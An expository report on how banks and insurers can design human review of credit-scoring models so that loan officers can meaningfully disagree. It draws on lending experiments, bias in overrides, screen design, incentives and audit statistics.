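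A bank can get the missing evidence by making some of the disputed loans anyway. Suppose officers want to refuse 400 applicants to whom the model gave a 6% chance of default, and the bank lends to a random 100 of them. If six default, the officers' doubts added nothing and the bank earns €40,000 on the test. If 20 default, the doubts were justified and the bank loses €100,000. This test is usually cheaper than lending to people whom both the model and the officer would refuse. But a default also hurts the borrower, so a bank should leave out anyone the officer thinks could not afford the instalments.

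Another way to judge overrides is to compare reviewers who differ in leniency. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 files to each of two officers. One approves 900 applicants, of whom 90 default, and the other approves 800, of whom 60 default. Because the assignment is random, the two groups of applicants should be similar, so the lenient officer's extra 100 approvals account for about 30 extra defaults. That is a default rate of about 30%, so the stricter officer seems right to refuse these applicants. The calculation assumes that the stricter officer approves only people whom the lenient officer would also have approved.

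*The Selective Labels Problem* uses a similar method to compare people with a model. The model ranks the lenient officer's 900 borrowers, whose outcomes are known, and rejects the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 50 of those 100 are among the 90 who defaulted, 40 defaults remain in 800 loans, a default rate of 5%, compared with the strict officer's 7.5% at the same approval rate. The method can't assess anyone whom even the lenient officer refused, and it fails if the bank gives the harder files to its better officers.

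### Car loans without an underwriter

The largest lending experiment compared people with a machine, but neither could overrule the other. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a US lender that buys car loans from dealers. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or an automated system. According to Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's 2021 slides, about 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

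The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the humans', with a return of 29.1% instead of 26.4%. They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8%. Some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers 0.44 percentage points more interest, or about $66 in the first year of a $15,000 loan. The lender can't tell whether the machine or the humans rejected more applicants who would have repaid.

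*Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This casts doubt on the usual advice to send difficult cases to a person. Jansen and colleagues define complexity as the expected size of the errors in forecasting default. A case that is hard to forecast from the records may be no easier for a person who has the same records.

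The gap between the machine and the underwriters was widest where underwriters had a reason to overlook risk. The lender imposed restrictions on high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, an underwriter could offer a competitive price and win the loan from rival lenders. Among loans just below the limit, the machine's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than the underwriters' loans.

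### When lenders may adjust the proposal

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing overrides. They worked with a credit-information platform used by suppliers who lend to other businesses by delivering goods before they are paid. A neural network proposed a credit line for each customer. In November 2018, the platform gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower the proposed line if they had information about the customer that the model lacked.

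The suppliers with the slider departed further from the proposals but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more than in the other group.

The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts. Payment got worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Orders grew 68% more among suppliers with the slider, so some may have knowingly accepted late payers to win business. That could be sensible for a supplier, even though it looks like a mistake in the payment records.

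The result gives only limited support for discretion. The experiment compared more discretion with less, because the other suppliers weren't bound by the model either. Across the sample, the amount lent differed from the proposed credit line by 62% on average. A "default" here includes a bill that is a few days late. Costello and colleagues didn't register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

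The arrangement most like a co-decision is at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the company let an AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Then a cap on interest rates made risky loans unprofitable and the AI rejected more applicants than the company wanted, so the company hired loan officers to make the final decision. An officer first reads the AI's report and talks for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who brought in the applicant.

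Chen and colleagues analysed about 18,500 loans that the officers approved in 2024. The AI had proposed refusing 60.9% of them. On average, the officers' decisions earned less profit than the AI's terms would have, by 0.5% of the amount lent. The median difference was almost zero, and the officers did better than the AI in 52% of cases, but a small number of very large losses pulled down their average.

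Chen and colleagues calculate a hypothetical profit under the AI by assuming that a borrower would have repaid the same proportion of a smaller loan at a higher rate. Where the AI proposed refusing a loan, they still use the amount and interest rate it suggested in case the company wanted to approve. Their main figure therefore can't show whether the company would have done better by refusing those loans, although they did earn less than the loans that both the AI and the officer approved. The study also leaves out everyone the officers refused.

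The officers made a large difference to borrowers. They charged 14.5% interest on average instead of the AI's 18.2%, lent about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000, and allowed 25 months to repay instead of 17. These changes added nothing to the company's profit. Many customers would still consider them an improvement, though probably not those who ended up owing more than they could repay.

### Scores that make people decide

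A score can also improve decisions without anyone following it. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran an experiment at a Colombian bank whose average loan was under $1,300. Loan officers gather information in the field, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch, and a branch committee then decides whether to lend. If the committee can't agree, it passes the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information.

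Researchers randomly assigned applications in eight branches to three procedures. Committees decided the first group without a credit score, saw the score while deliberating on the second, and had to reach a provisional decision on the third before seeing it. Seeing a score reduced the share of undecided cases by more than 40%. In the third group, three quarters of the improvement happened before the score appeared, and committees almost never changed their provisional decision afterwards.

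The score therefore seems to have worked mainly because committee members expected it. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that people may care about looking like good judges, and that a score others can see makes their judgement easier to assess. Default rates also fell in these branches compared with similar ones elsewhere in the bank, but that comparison was not randomised. The committees were not overruling a proposal, and they rejected few applications because officers had already screened out weak ones. The experiment still shows that a model can lead people to use their own information better.

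ASU News reports that in Tian Lu's lending experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, encouraging loan officers to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically made their decisions more accurate and fairer. Disagreeing with the AI sometimes led to better outcomes for both the lender and the borrower.

### Underwriters who disagree with each other

In insurance, the best-known evidence is about underwriters working without a model, and comes from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021). An insurance company asked several of its underwriters to each set premiums for the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same case to differ by about 10% of the average of the two, but the median difference was 55%.

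If the average of two such premiums is €1,000, one underwriter charges €725 and the other €1,275. Whatever the right price is, at least one of them is off by €275 or more. These errors don't cancel out for the insurer, because customers quoted too much go elsewhere while those quoted too little stay.

A conventional pricing model always gives the same answer for the same file. One that undercharges everyone by €150 is biased, but it is still closer to the right price than an underwriter who is correct on average but typically misses by €275. Such an underwriter will often override a good proposal because his own number came out differently that day, which raises f. He will also correct some bad proposals by luck.

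The audit's findings are a strong argument against letting underwriters replace a model's price with their general impression, but a much weaker one against letting them correct a specific error, such as the blood pressure reading that the model misclassified as a chronic illness. The audit measured disagreement about identical written cases, so it left out whatever an underwriter might learn by calling the applicant's doctor. The underwriters also did not see a model's proposal, which might have brought their premiums closer together.

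### Is the combination better than either alone?

Suppose an officer alone would be right in 80% of cases, the model alone in 90%, and the two together in 87%. For a bank that must employ the officer anyway, adding the model is an improvement. But a bank that is free to automate would make three fewer mistakes in every 100 cases by using the model alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses appeared in decision tasks, and the combination did better in tasks where people had to create something. The combination also tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the human, and to underperform it when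 that was the AI.

Arithmetic explains part of the last result. If the officer and the model above make independent mistakes in yes-or-no decisions, they disagree in 26 of every 100 cases. The model is right in 18 of those and the officer in eight. To do better than the model alone, the officer has to make the right final choice in more than 18 of the 26, even though his first answer is right in only eight. He needs some way to recognise those eight cases, and a general sense of confidence won't provide it.

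Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, cite a medical example in which clinicians chose antidepressants. Those who had a model's recommendations were no more accurate than those who didn't, and both groups did significantly worse than the model alone.

These results give lenders reason to doubt that people and models naturally complement each other. They don't show whether a loan officer should make the final decision, because in many experiments the participants know nothing that the machine doesn't. By contrast, the suppliers in Costello and colleagues' study had dealt with their customers for years or had investigated them before the first sale. The average across 106 experiments also includes many tasks unlike lending.

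### Discretion can widen or narrow a racial gap

In 1999 the US Department of Justice sued Deposit Guaranty National Bank, in Mississippi, over home-improvement loans. The bank scored applicants but let its officers override the scores. According to the government, black applicants were about three times as likely to be refused as white applicants with comparable scores. The bank settled for about $3 million, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

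Repayment records alone would not reveal whether loan officers override the model more readily for one group than another. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 black applicants score just below the cut-off and are equally creditworthy. Officers approve 100 of the white applicants and 40 of the black applicants, and nearly all 140 repay. The overrides look like good judgement, even though the officers were much more willing to make exceptions for white applicants. A lower default rate among the 40 would suggest that officers held black applicants to a higher standard, though it could also mean that the black applicants included more very safe borrowers.

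Alex Albright found a similar pattern in Kentucky's courts. A 2011 reform linked recommended bail conditions to a risk score, so judges had to override the default if they wanted to demand money from lower-risk defendants. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of her study, judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention. Albright also found that judges in whiter counties followed the new default more than judges elsewhere, so some of the gap can arise even if each judge treats the defendants in their own court alike.

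At the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, workers reduced racial disparity by departing from the algorithm's recommendations. Cheng and co-authors (2022) compared four years of the workers' decisions with what would have happened if they had followed the algorithm. The difference between the shares of black and white children whose cases were investigated was 9 percentage points, but would have been 20 points with the algorithm alone. In interviews, workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm got wrong.

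The gap could have narrowed because the workers investigated fewer black families unnecessarily, or because they missed some children whose cases needed investigating, so it doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better. But it does show that bias can come from the score as well as from the person overriding it. The hotline workers seem to have corrected a disparity in the algorithm, while the Kentucky judges added one to their defaults.

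A bank can't infer from either case what its own officers will do. It has to compare overrides between groups at similar scores, and count approvals below the cut-off separately from refusals above it. Otherwise it could miss a difference in treatment, because the total number of overrides could be the same for both groups even if officers approve more white applicants below the cut-off and refuse more black applicants above it.

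### What the officer knows and what he wants

Discretion helps when an officer knows something relevant to repayment that the model lacks or handles wrongly. The translator's parental leave and settled debt are both examples. At the Chinese lender, officers tended to add more value when their notes discussed a borrower's suppliers and customers, a relative willing to help with payments, or the story behind a lawsuit. The effects were modest, with none exceeding 13% of a standard deviation in the officers' effect on profit.

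People may now have less information that the model lacks. Costello and colleagues infer from their social media result that models already use facts that only a person would once have looked up. The Chinese company's AI collects more than 20,000 variables about a borrower, but it still has no direct access to her own explanation of past events. Suppliers with the slider departed from the model more in newer business relationships than in older ones. Costello and colleagues explain that suppliers research new customers heavily, while the model has few past transactions to learn from. An officer might likewise have information about a new applicant that the model lacks, although the slider did not improve payment significantly more for new customers than for old ones.

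The same freedom lets an officer act on motives unrelated to the applicant's ability to repay. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value when they had personal ties to the borrower or to the employee who brought her in. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. These effects were somewhat larger than those of useful information. Complex applications and fatigue also reduced the officers' contribution.

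Chen and colleagues count a referral by one of the loan officer's acquaintances as useful information, because a friend may know that the borrower is reliable. But the officer may also be reluctant to refuse someone a friend recommended. The bank can't separate these two influences by reading "recommended by an acquaintance" in the file, but it can check later how such loans perform.

People sometimes overrule the model to serve a legitimate goal that the score leaves out. Lee and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. Youth may raise the risk of another offence and still be a good reason for mercy. A public lender might likewise accept a higher default rate on loans for wheelchair ramps. It should then write this into its policy, so that an applicant's chances don't depend on whether the loan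 officer handling the case shares the goal.

Xu and Dean explore a more radical answer to bad motives, which is to change the prediction the officer sees. In their example, a loan manager is too pessimistic and treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. A model that has learned this about him could display 94%, which he would reduce to 80%. The mathematics works only if he has no private information or can enter all of it into the model, and in either case there is little reason to ask him. Altering the prediction would also be hard to reconcile with laws under which reviewers are expected to understand the model's output.

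Changing the officers' incentives is a more open approach. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to evaluate its officers explicitly on both the number of loans they approved and the default rate of those loans. Afterwards their private information added more value, and personal ties and Friday deadlines did less damage. Falling behind colleagues was at least as harmful as before, and complexity and fatigue did more damage, perhaps because officers now had to think harder about each loan.

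## How should the review be designed so that the person can disagree?

A loan officer can know that the translator settled her debt and still refuse her a loan. He may have read the file with the model's 12% in mind and given the payment little weight, or he may need his manager's consent to approve her and not think it worth asking. A bank can change both what he sees and what happens to him when he disagrees. Changes to the screen are easier to test in an experiment than changes to pay or authority, so the evidence on them is better.

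### A first judgement before the proposal

The bank can hide the model's proposal until the officer has read the file and recorded a provisional estimate. If he writes 7% and then sees the model's 12%, he has a specific difference to explain. An officer who sees the 12% first may never arrive at a different estimate.

An earlier online experiment tested this idea on a task far from lending. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and co-authors had 199 people look at photos of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the questions it had overlooked the crucial ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others met a "cognitive forcing function", an obstacle that makes people think before they can accept advice. They had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.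 These are the shares who picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and reasons at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% |

Forced reflection undid less than half of the harm caused by the wrong suggestions. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two.

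The averages also imply that people who had to reflect did slightly worse when the AI was right, getting about 67% correct instead of 72%. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, forced reflection improves the overall result only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five, and a decent credit model may well be wrong less often than that. Participants who liked or trusted the system more also did worse when it was wrong, so a bank shouldn't choose a screen by asking its officers which one they prefer.

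Professionals seem to be less affected by the order in which they see the score and the application. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, judge real past applications. They randomly varied which came first and whether the specialist gave an estimate before seeing both. Neither change had a systematic effect on decisions, but only about one case in ten began with the score, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Anchoring can also do harm by making people stop looking for information too early, and these specialists had little to look for because each applicant was described by just eight facts on one page.

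The method can also fail in the other direction. Barot warns that someone who has already decided may find it hard to change their mind, and thinks an independent judgement is most useful when the person's opinion isn't yet fixed. The Colombian loan committees almost never revised their provisional decisions, which is consistent with this warning. A bank can reduce the risk by asking the officer for an estimate and any open questions instead of a verdict. A question such as "Why did her income fall in March?" is easier to abandon than a decision to refuse the loan.

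The bank should not feed the first estimate into a formula. If it averaged the officer's number with the model's 12%, an officer who thinks the risk is 9% would get 10.5%, which means a refusal. He would then have a reason to write 5% instead. Officers in a hurry may also enter the same number every time, and then the minute or two the step takes per file is wasted.

### What should the screen show?

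Dreyfuss and Hoong mainly wanted to know whether loan specialists decide better with a less precise signal from a model. The model scored each applicant's chance of repaying on time from 0 to 100. Specialists saw the exact score, only whether it was above a threshold, or no information from the model.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
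| The exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the model would have been right 82% of the time.

A yes-or-no message can lead to better decisions than the full score because people give their own impression too much weight. Suppose a specialist dislikes an application that scores 58. The score looks unimpressive, so he refuses, although the applicant will probably repay. If he sees only "above 50", which covers every score from 51 to 99, he approves because that is a stronger endorsement than a 58. The reverse happens below the threshold.

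The threshold has to match the cost of mistakes. In the experiment, every correct decision earned the same ten-cent bonus, so the right threshold was 50, and the other two thresholds did no better than showing nothing. A bank that loses €9,000 on a default and earns €1,000 on a good loan would need a threshold of 90.

None of this shows that a coarse signal helps people disagree. The model had all the facts that the specialists had, so on average they improved by deferring to it more often. The exact number becomes useful again when the officer has learned something new, because he would see the same red light for an applicant with a 12% risk of default as for one with a 40% risk. Suppose a phone call gives him a reason to halve an applicant's odds of default. A 12% risk would fall to about 6%, and he should approve, but a 40% risk would fall only to 25%, and he should still refuse.

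Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a task in which people knew things the AI didn't. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability. The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of the estimate and used this to predict how well five designs would work. A second experiment confirmed the predictions to within 1.6 percentage points.

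The best design depended on whether a person had to decide every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, people did about as well on the rest with or without its estimate, because an estimate near 50% contains little information. When people decided every case, hiding the estimate made their decisions significantly worse, but a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure.

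At a bank, however, an estimate is "uncertain" when it is close to the cut-off. The translator's 12% is close to the cut-off but far from 50%, so hiding it permanently would lose more information than hiding an estimate near 50%. A bank can get most of the benefit by hiding it for only the first few minutes.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimate the effect of replacing the 2024 model in their fact-checking experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. The best joint design would still assign some cases to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. As models improve, an officer who only rereads the model's own data will have less to add, however the screen is designed.

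An accurate score can still mislead an officer who counts the same evidence twice. Suppose freelancers default 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19, and a few months of low income double those odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. The officer reads the bank statements and arrives at 9.5%. When he sees that the model's estimate is also 9.5%, he treats it as new evidence and doubles the odds again. This brings his estimate to 17%, and he refuses someone whom he and the model would each have approved alone.

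*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out when it matters that a reviewer double counts evidence the AI has already used. If the reviewer and the AI have mostly different evidence, the reviewer gains from the advice even if he ignores the overlap. If their evidence partly overlaps, advice from a weak AI makes him worse off and the institution should withhold it, while advice from a strong enough AI still makes up for the double counting. This result is theoretical, but it suggests the simple precaution of listing on the screen the facts that the score already includes.

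### Ranges and reasons

A bank could replace a single risk estimate of 12% with a range, such as 8% to 17%, to show the officer that the 10% cut-off lies inside it. However, in Buçinca and co-authors' experiment, adding the AI's confidence to its uncertain suggestions made no significant difference. A range also depends on what the model can measure. If the bank has seen thousands of freelancers with a dip in income, the range around their average risk will be narrow, even though some are on parental leave and others are losing clients.

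Reasons give the officer something to check. As Barot points out, the officer can hardly contest a bare number without redoing the calculation behind it. But reasons can also make a wrong proposal more convincing. The participants who got only 8% right saw the AI's reasons and a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Most of them didn't notice that the crucial ingredient was in the photo but missing from the list. The translator's parental leave is also missing from the model's reasons.

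The model may also give wrong reasons for a correct proposal. Barot describes a 2024 study of a model that diagnosed patients from medical images. It often reached the correct diagnosis through faulty reasoning, because it had misread the image. A reviewer who spots such a mistake may reject a good proposal. Banks that let a language model write the reasons for a refusal should expect the same problem.

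In Tian Lu's recent lending experiment, overrides were valuable mainly when evaluators had noticed the algorithm contradicting itself. Reasons should therefore be worded so that contradictions are easy to see. An officer who reads "unpaid debt of €640, last updated 26 months ago" can look for that amount and date in the bank statements, while "weak payment history" gives the officer nothing to compare.

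The reviewer also needs to know where the model tends to go wrong. Barot suggests that developers share the model's known weaknesses and test results. He also describes experiments in which people practised on selected examples of an AI's successes and failures, and then got better at deciding when to leave a question to it. A bank could train officers on twenty old files, including a few where the model was confident but wrong.

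### Facts that the model lacks

A better screen can't show a fact that nobody has collected. Züger and colleagues list factors that influence staff at German banks, including personal contact with the applicant for front-desk advisers and freedom to depart from the system for risk analysts. The adviser who can talk to the translator therefore has less freedom to approve her than the analyst, who may never speak to her. The bank can fix this by letting the analyst phone her or by bringing the adviser into the review.

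Phoning applicants can easily earn a bank more than the calls cost. The 100 freelancers with the same dip in income have an average risk of 12%, so a bank with a 10% cut-off refuses them all, although 25 of them were on leave and have a risk of only 6%. Calling all 100 for four minutes each takes less than seven hours. If they all answer truthfully, the bank can identify those 25 and earn an average of €400 on each, or €10,000 in total.

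Some applicants won't answer truthfully, so the officer should ask for a document, such as an official notice of parental benefits. An applicant who is charming or speaks his language well may also sway him. To limit this, the bank can have officers ask everyone whose income has dropped by more than a third the same open question about the reason. The officer asks the applicant about her income, not her family plans, and lets her decide what to mention.

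Applicants who miss the officer's phone call lose their chance to explain if the officer has to close the file the same day. These may be the people with the least control over their working hours. A written message with a few days to reply would give them that chance at almost no cost.

### Protected time

The specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment took about 43 seconds per application when they saw the message based on the threshold of 50, about three seconds less than when they saw the exact score. The paper presents this as a further advantage, but it is a small one, saving 1 hour and 40 minutes over 2,000 files. Forty-three seconds may be enough to consider eight facts, but it is too short to find a two-year-old payment in a bank statement.

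A daily cap on files protects an officer's time better than a target average does. If he has six hours a day for reviews and each takes 15 minutes, the cap is 24 files. When 30 arrive, six go to a colleague or wait until the next day, and his manager sees the queue growing. Without a cap, he reviews all 30 by spending only 12 minutes on each, and his manager doesn't see that he is short of time.

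Forcing officers to keep each file open for 15 minutes would achieve little, because they can answer e-mails in the meantime. The bank should also exclude time spent waiting for an applicant's reply from an officer's turnaround time, so that asking the applicant a question doesn't worsen his figures.

### Reasons for agreeing

Many forms require a written justification only when the officer disagrees with the model, so agreeing is quicker. Suppose disagreeing takes six extra minutes and the officer has doubts about five of his 24 files. Disagreeing on all five would add half an hour, enough time to review two other files.

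The remedy is to ask the officer for the same short note whether he agrees or disagrees with the model. He records the fact that mattered most, where he found it, and what would have changed his decision. The note has to show that he looked into the case, so "No invoices since June; she says her main client has left" would qualify, but "Income too low" would not, because he could have copied it from the screen. At two minutes each, 24 notes take 48 minutes a day. That is more than the five long dissent forms took, but the officer no longer saves time by agreeing.

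Officers will develop stock phrases, and software can write a plausible note in a second. Requiring each note to cite a document and a date makes empty notes harder to produce, but not impossible. A bank that can't spare 48 minutes could ask for notes only on refusals, whether or not the model proposed them. Approving an applicant would then be slightly quicker than refusing one, which would partly offset officers' fear of having their names on a bad loan. The bank would need some other check on careless approvals.

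### Who may approve, and who pays for mistakes?

An officer who can hold back a refusal but not replace it with an approval has very little power. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, call this "trivial monitoring", because the person can stop the process but can't otherwise influence its result. In an "endpoint action", the system hands the case over and the person completes the decision. In an "involved interaction", the person and the system pass work back and forth several times. The officer might correct the false debt, rerun the model, then look into whatever still counts against the applicant. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person has more chances to notice a problem before the process ends.

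The officer should be able to approve the translator's €12,000 loan without a superior's consent. Banks have good reasons to limit what one person can lend, but the limit should depend on the amount and apply equally to approvals and refusals. If approving a loan over €25,000 requires a second signature, refusing one should too. If only overrides need approval, everyone can see that the bank expects officers to agree with the model.

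The way reviewers are paid can undo their authority to disagree. Züger and colleagues note that a reviewer whose bonus or promotion depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on the volume of loans. Neither bonus rewards the reviewer for preventing a wrong refusal, because the lender doesn't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

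The bank can judge a loan officer's overrides as a group rather than punish him for single defaults. Suppose he approves 50 applicants against the model's advice and estimates their average risk of default at 7%. He should expect three or four defaults. Even if his estimates are perfect, he will see five or more about 27% of the time, so five defaults are no reason to reprimand him, though ten would be.

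The bank can also recognize a loan officer for finding errors that it can verify without waiting to see whether the loan is repaid, such as a settled debt listed as unpaid. It shouldn't pay a fee for each error, or officers will start reporting trivial ones, such as misspelled street names.

Whether people feel able to disagree also depends heavily on what Züger and colleagues call the error culture. They ask whether people discuss weaknesses openly or treat criticism of the system as unwelcome, and whether staff fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision. An officer who has watched a colleague suffer for one bad override is likely to avoid overriding the system himself, even if the policy manual allows it.

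### An escalation route that leads somewhere

The officer may escalate a case when he is unsure or the loan is above his limit. If it goes to his own manager, the second reviewer has the same targets and may have told him to refuse more freelancers. The second reviewer should therefore report to a different manager and have no connection with the first decision.

Barot's review includes an arrangement much like the hybrid confirmation tree, in which the person who settles a disagreement ideally doesn't know who gave which answer. A bank can approximate this by giving the second reviewer the full file and the notes from the phone call, but not the model's proposal or the first officer's conclusion. If she sees only cases where he disagreed with the model, she can guess what he concluded, so the bank has to mix in some cases where he agreed.

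Every escalation also needs a deadline and a stated outcome if nobody answers. If the refusal goes out by default, the second reviewer can block a dissent by not replying. For a loan of ordinary size, the bank could let the first officer's decision stand after two working days without a reply.

The risk to the bank is modest. An unanswered escalation leads to a loan that, on average, earns €400 if the officer's 6% estimate of the applicant's risk is correct, or loses €200 if the model's 12% estimate is correct. An unanswered case should pass to a named deputy if the loan is large or the officer doubts that the applicant can afford the instalments, because a loan she can't repay would hurt her too. An insurer can keep temporary cover running until someone answers, and a university can hold the place.

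### When the same dissent keeps coming back

An officer who overrides the model for a freelancer on parental leave helps only that applicant, and the next one still needs an officer who thinks to ask. Züger and colleagues warn that a system's decisions stop improving if nobody documents and analyses its errors, and that this can also affect staff's view of the system's competence. They suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and share the lessons with the staff involved.

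That person needs a rule for when to act. Suppose officers normally override 5% of proposals, and last month the bank had 100 applications from freelancers with a dip in income. Five overrides would be ordinary, but twelve or more would happen by chance less than once in 200 months. If the bank watches 20 such groups and acts at twelve overrides, it will get about one false alarm a year, which is tolerable.

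Twelve overrides should start an inquiry with a fixed deadline, say ten working days. In the meantime, the bank can stop showing officers the model's proposals for this group and let them decide alone. Suspending the model for one group is much less disruptive than switching it off entirely, so managers are more likely to do it. The bank may find that the model ignores parental leave, and add a question to its form. It may also find that two officers dislike the model, or that one has been generous to freelancers.

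The rule fails if officers rarely override the model, because there are then too few dissents to count. Seeded cases and audits can show whether overrides are rare because the model is good.

### The moral crumple zone

M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues explain that a moral crumple zone instead protects the system, and a possibly faulty AI can stay in use.

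Suppose the translator complains about being refused credit and the bank replies that an experienced officer made the decision. That is formally true, but the officer had five minutes, the false entry was the only record of the debt on his screen, and he would have needed his manager's consent to approve her. The bank reprimands him, and the model rejects the next freelancer for the same reason. Chiodo and colleagues call this scapegoating. They also cite Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed government algorithms and shield vendors and agencies from accountability.

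Improving the review can make it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake. If the officer corrects the data, reruns the model and changes his estimate, the mistake can come from any of these steps. Chiodo and colleagues see this as a general trade-off, and want the law to distinguish between arrangements when it assigns responsibility. Barot adds that more freedom usually brings more personal risk. An officer with full authority and full liability might reasonably prefer less of both.

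Barot therefore wants the institution and the developer to share responsibility. The institution would bear the operational risk, while the developer would be responsible for making sure that the system works properly and that users have the means to learn how to use it. Part of this arrangement already applies to US mortgage lenders. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that a lender remains liable for selling them a loan that breaks the rules, even if the companies' own software recommended approval. This liability protects the buyer of a bad loan but not an applicant whom the lender wrongly refused.

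An officer who bears no responsibility may stop caring, and having to answer to others does seem to make people less inclined to follow a machine blindly. The bank can keep that benefit by compensating the applicant itself and asking the officer only to explain what he checked. He should answer for ignoring a payment he could see, and the bank should answer for missing one he had no way to find.

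### A refused loan, reviewed again

At present the officer opens the translator's file, sees "refuse, 12%", reads for five minutes and confirms. In a redesigned review, he first sees her application, bank statements and credit record without the model's proposal. He writes down his own estimate, 9%, and asks why her income fell for four months and whether she still owes the €640.

He searches the bank statements for the creditor's name and finds that she paid the debt two years ago. The statements don't explain the income, so he phones her. She tells him about her parental leave and sends him the benefit notice and her latest invoices that afternoon. If she hadn't answered, he would have sent her a message and set the file aside until shortly before she needs the money.

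He opens the proposal only now. He marks the debt as settled and reruns the model, which lowers its estimate to 10.5%. This estimate still leads to a refusal, because the model cannot take the leave into account. He puts her risk at 6%, approves the loan on his own authority, and records the payment date and the benefit notice as his reasons. The bank tells her which credit bureau has the false entry. His note about the leave goes to the person who oversees the model, who has received several like it this month.

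These are rough estimates of what the steps would add to an average file:

| Step | Extra minutes |
|---|---|
| Writing a first estimate and open questions | 2 |
| Checking the credit record against bank statements | 3 |
| Phoning the applicant (four minutes, in three files out of ten) | 1.2 |
| Opening the proposal, correcting entries and rerunning the model | 1 |
| Recording a reason, whatever the decision | 2 |
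| Second review (ten minutes, in one file out of ten) | 1 |
| Total | 10.2 |

Each review takes about 15 minutes instead of five. At 2,000 files a month, this requires 507 hours instead of 167, or roughly four officers instead of one and a third.

A bank that can't do all of this should cut the written estimate first, because the evidence that writing a number down helps professionals is weak. It can still hide the proposal while the officer reads, which takes no time. It should keep the bank statements and the phone call, which take just over four minutes. Without them, the officer would have had no information about the translator that the model didn't have.

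## How can one tell whether the review is real?

Even if a bank allows fifteen minutes per file, hides the model's proposal at first and gives its officers full authority, they may still click "confirm" without looking. The bank's ordinary records include the number of overrides and the time officers spent on each file. These figures can expose a sham review, but the bank has to run tests to show that a review is good.

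### What the number of overrides can show

Suppose officers settle 2,000 proposals in a month, 5% of the proposals are wrong, and the officers override four. They can correct a wrong proposal only by overriding it, so they caught at most four of about 100 errors. In general,

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ the model's error rate,

which here is 0.2% ÷ 5%, or 4%.

Here, a proposal is wrong if a careful officer with enough time would have changed it, for example because it relies on a debt that the applicant has settled. A sound approval doesn't become wrong if the borrower later loses her job unexpectedly.

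The bank rarely knows the exact error rate, but a rough estimate is often enough. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, the officers caught at most 10% of the errors, and if 8% are wrong, at most 2.5%. The estimate must be for the files officers see, because referred cases may contain more mistakes than the rest.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, says that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That is a fair conclusion after 2,000 files, but not after 20. If the machine's error rate is 5%, it makes no errors in 36% of batches of 20 files, and the officer is then right to confirm every decision.

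A high override rate does not prove that the review is good. Suppose three officers each receive 2,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. One of them, Officer C, picks his overrides at random.

| Officer | Overrides | Wrong proposals corrected | Right proposals spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 98 |
| B | 100 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 5 | 95 | 190 |

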